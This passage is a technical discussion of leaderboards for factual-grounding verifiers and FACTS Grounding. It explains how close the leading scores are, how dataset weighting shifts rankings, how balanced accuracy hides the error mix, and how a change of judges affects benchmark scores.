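| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 60.6 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 59.9 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 60.2 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 89.2 |

The five systems below GauntletScore are decision models, which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. GauntletScore combines two such models with a general-purpose frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone scored 79.6 and the full system scored 80.0, a difference within the margin of error.

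The leading scores are too close to show which verifier is best. GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5. GauntletScore is level with nimble-v4-max only when AggreFact-CNN is included, and that dataset has 558 claims but counts as much as RAGTruth, which has 16,371. Without AggreFact-CNN, nimble-v4-max leads by 80.6 to 79.8.

Progress on the benchmark has been slow. LLM-AggreFact's early account, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ranked Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B first, and Godbole and Jia measured that model's average at 77.4 on the validation claims. The current leaders score about two points higher, though on the test claims, which are different. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo already scored about 60, the same as the best systems of November 2026. When such different systems stop at the same score, doubtful labels or missing evidence are probably part of the reason.

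The average also doesn't show how often the verifier makes each type of error. The two decision models inside GauntletScore each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 78%, even though each accepted about a third of the unsupported claims. If 90% of a writing model's claims are supported, about 4% of the claims that such a verifier accepts are unsupported, and this rises to about 27% if only half of the model's claims are supported.

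Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can err in opposite directions. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo had an Se of 68% and an Sp of 53%, while Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B had nearly the reverse. Godbole and Jia found that, on a set of media interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the remaining share of unsupported claims by 12.3 points, while a smaller MiniCheck model with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2 points.

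FACTS Grounding, another well-known ranking, compares models that write answers, not verifiers. Each model answers a request from a supplied document, and language models judge whether the document supports the answer. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version with 1,719 examples and three judges, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. Google DeepMind (2025) later included a second version in a suite of four tests. Gemini 3 Pro led the suite with 68.8%, but its grounding score of 69.0% was below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%.

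Those scores date from December 2025, so they cover no model released in 2026. The drop from 83.6% doesn't show that newer models invent more, because the second version also has new judges, and judges with a higher Sp would give the same answers lower scores.
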